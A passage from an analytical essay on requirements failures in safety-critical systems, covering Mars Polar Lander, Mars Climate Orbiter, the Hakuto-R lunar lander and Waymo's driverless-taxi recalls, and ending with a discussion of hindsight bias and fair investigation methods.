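The requirement itself was also flawed because it did not mention the false signals it was supposed to guard against. A programmer who received it could have waited until 12 metres and then used the stored signal, arguing that the software had not used any data before then. The requirement would have been harder to misread if it had given the reason: "The legs can produce false signals as they unfold, so the software shall discard every touchdown reading taken above 12 metres."

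The code needed only a small change to clear the stored signal before the software began to act on the sensors. The larger job was to find out what else in the system requirements had been left out of the software. Testing could also have exposed the error, but the sensors had faulty wiring when the team tested the unfolding of the legs. After correcting the wiring, the team repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the unfolding.

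NASA had lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, ten weeks earlier, mainly because a program on the ground did not meet a correct requirement. The program calculated the effect of small thruster firings on the spacecraft's path. Its interface specification called for results in newton-seconds, but the program supplied them in pound-force seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of about 4.45, and the spacecraft came in much too low over Mars. The repair was to correct the program and the checks that should have caught the error, since rewriting the requirement would not have helped.

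The Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, failed in April 2023 because of a change to its environment. According to ispace, the measured altitude jumped when the lander passed over the rim of a crater on its approach to the Moon and the ground dropped away by about three kilometres. The software rejected readings too far from its own estimate, so it treated the correct reading as a sensor fault. The lander was still about five kilometres up when the software estimated that it had reached the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

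The filter was a sensible precaution, because a faulty altimeter could also destroy a lander. It relied on the assumption that a sudden large jump in altitude meant a fault, which is reasonable over flat ground. But ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and the new approach crossed the crater rim. The company said its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route.

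This is a failure of change-impact analysis. When the site changed, someone needed to search for every requirement and assumption that involved the shape of the ground. Removing the filter would be the wrong repair, since the next altimeter might really be faulty. The team could instead compare each jump with a map of the terrain and reject only the jumps that the map does not explain. (ispace investigated its own failure, and no outside board has published a comparable analysis.)

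### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When it recalls its software, it must describe the defect in a filing to NHTSA. These filings are brief, and Waymo does not publish its internal requirements, so an outsider can usually answer only some of the five questions.

The table covers recalls from 2025 and 2026. Figures up to July 2026 come from the filings, except the number of vehicles in the flooded-road recall, which comes from *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business). The November figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

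| Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Collided with chains, gates and similar barriers | Complete by 26 December 2024 |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off too early after stopping or slowing for a school bus | Complete by 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim limits by 20 April 2026 |
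| June 2026, amended 2 July | 3,871 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | Complete by 29 June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None by the end of November |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not respond properly to people directing traffic | Complete by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo often updates its cars' software before it files a recall. A team tracing the failure behind a recall would therefore need the requirements for the software release in which the failure occurred, not those in force on the filing date.

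**School buses.** Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, so this requirement was already known. In October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause more clearly than the company's other filings. The cars stopped, or began to stop, for the school buses. Waymo had also designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on.

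Both rules are sensible, but the cars needed to give the right one priority when both applied, as with the care robot's rules for smoke and for falls. The rule about priority vehicles already existed and had not caused this behaviour before, which shows that a change can expose a conflict in a part of the system that nobody has touched. To find the problem in advance, someone would have had to trace the effects of the new predictions through to the rule about school buses. Waymo fixed the problem by giving priority to staying still. It is unclear from the filing whether the mistake was in a written requirement or only in the software.

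Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions from this behaviour. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* quotes the company as saying its November update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. That is a weaker standard than the careful and competent driver. Austin's school district documented 19 incidents and, according to an email from NHTSA, asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. That would have narrowed the operating conditions until the company had shown its fix worked.

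The incidents continued. NTSB investigators are examining several in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, and have not yet determined a cause. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

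This does not show that the update had no effect. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first incident it traced to the defect, and the query came about fifty weeks later. If the incidents had been split evenly between the two periods, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than four-fifths, even before allowing for a larger fleet. The public cannot work out the real rate because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the total count is hidden. Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March adds little, because a car can pass a bus without the police noticing. The first incident in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation.

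Nobody has published the cause of the later incidents. If the cars still stopped and then moved off, the new priority may be incomplete. If they never slowed down, they may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals. Each problem would need a different repair, and recordings from the cars should help investigators tell which one occurred.

**Closed freeway lanes.** In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how often each occurred. The first explanation suggests a wrong priority between requirements, while the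 second suggests that the cars did not meet a correct requirement.

Waymo changed both and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone. It also improved how it identified planned closures. This changes the system boundary, because information about a closure can come from a road authority's plans before any camera can see a sign. Engineers may already have had requirements for these behaviours and failed to meet them, so the changes do not prove that the requirements were missing.

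Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. He also describes a Waymo that briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

The June filing concerns construction zones, and the November one concerns closed lanes. A police roadblock can close a lane without cones or workers, so a requirement written only for construction zones would not cover that closure. But California's regulator based its ban on repeated incursions into construction zones, which the June remedy was supposed to prevent. An overly narrow requirement could therefore explain only some of the incidents, and Waymo has not said whether it had one.

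The other November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers says the recall covers cars that failed to stay stopped for an officer's signals.

A human driver whom an officer has told to wait does not normally set off just because a van passes in front of the officer. This suggests a requirement that an instruction stay in force until the officer replaces it or leaves. The requirement would have to define "leaves", because a car that has lost sight of an officer cannot immediately tell whether the officer has gone. The published accounts do not show whether Waymo already had such a requirement. If it did, the fault could lie in how the car kept track of the officer.

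The wording of the other filings also limits what an outsider can infer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It attributes them to how the cars detected or responded to the barriers, but the cause field is blank. The cause could be a failure of detection, a failure of requirements, or each in different collisions.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be flooded too deeply to drive through. Since the car had already detected the water in those cases, a better detector alone would not help. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. These changes kept the cars away from the danger but did not establish why their response had been too weak.

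### What a reasonable team could have known

If a failure counted as a requirements failure whenever an additional requirement might have prevented it, every failure would count, and tracing would no longer help anyone choose a repair. Even for Mars Climate Orbiter, an investigator could write with hindsight, "The navigation software shall reject thruster data that disagree with the spacecraft's tracked path," and that requirement might have saved the mission.

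People also overestimate how foreseeable an accident was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending to have been more likely than people who didn't know. Those who knew were largely unaware that this had affected their judgement.

A fairer test is whether a reasonable team could have elicited the requirement with the knowledge and methods available at the time. By that test, Uber's omission is hard to excuse. People often cross city streets away from crosswalks, and Arizona had laws about it. The false signals from Mars Polar Lander's legs had appeared in the project's own tests. The crater rim on Hakuto-R's route was visible on maps of the Moon, though someone still had to recognize that it mattered for a filter other engineers had designed.

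The school-bus conflict is less clear-cut. The traffic rule was obvious, but the dangerous combination appeared only after an update to the predictions. Reviewers of the two rules could have asked what happens if the car concludes that it is blocking the bus it has stopped for. That question is easy to ask about one pair of rules, but a system with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, too many for a team to discuss at length. It would have been reasonable to expect Waymo to check the pairs that involve children and stopped vehicles, but less reasonable to expect it to predict every effect of the update.

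The hidden officer is easier to foresee. An analyst who applies the HAZOP guide words "no" and "intermittent" to an officer's hand signals would quickly think of a passing van blocking the view. If Waymo had no requirement for this case, an ordinary hazard analysis could have produced one.

A team can partly correct for hindsight by giving the original documents to analysts who do not know about the accident. If eight out of ten analysts working separately raise the problem, the team should probably have found it too. If only one does, in a list of 300 concerns, the team is much harder to blame. The length of the list matters because the original team had to decide which concerns deserved time and money without knowing, as the investigator does, which one would cause harm. This method works poorly for famous accidents such as Tempe, which most safety engineers will recognise from the first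 page of the documents.

Knowing how a failure happened can also lead a team to write the missing requirement too narrowly. After Tempe, a team could require its cars to recognise a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night, but that would leave out a person pushing a shopping trolley. A broader requirement would have the car predict the path of anything moving towards its lane, even if the software cannot classify it, and slow down early enough to stop. This covers the trolley and the horse on the shuttle's route, and it gives designers much more guidance than a rule against collisions.

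The broader requirement would also make the car slow unnecessarily for blowing rubbish and for people who walk towards the kerb and stop there. Uber added its one-second delay to deal with false alarms of this kind. An investigator who looks only at the Tempe crash sees the braking that would have helped, but not the unnecessary braking on other journeys, so the team should test the new requirement on thousands of ordinary journeys before adopting it.

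Future investigations would be fairer if teams recorded the concerns they considered and rejected, with their reasons. An investigator could then tell a danger nobody had thought of from one the team had judged too unlikely. In the first case, the team needs a better way of finding requirements. In the second, the team needs to find out why its estimate was wrong and which other estimates relied on the same reasoning.
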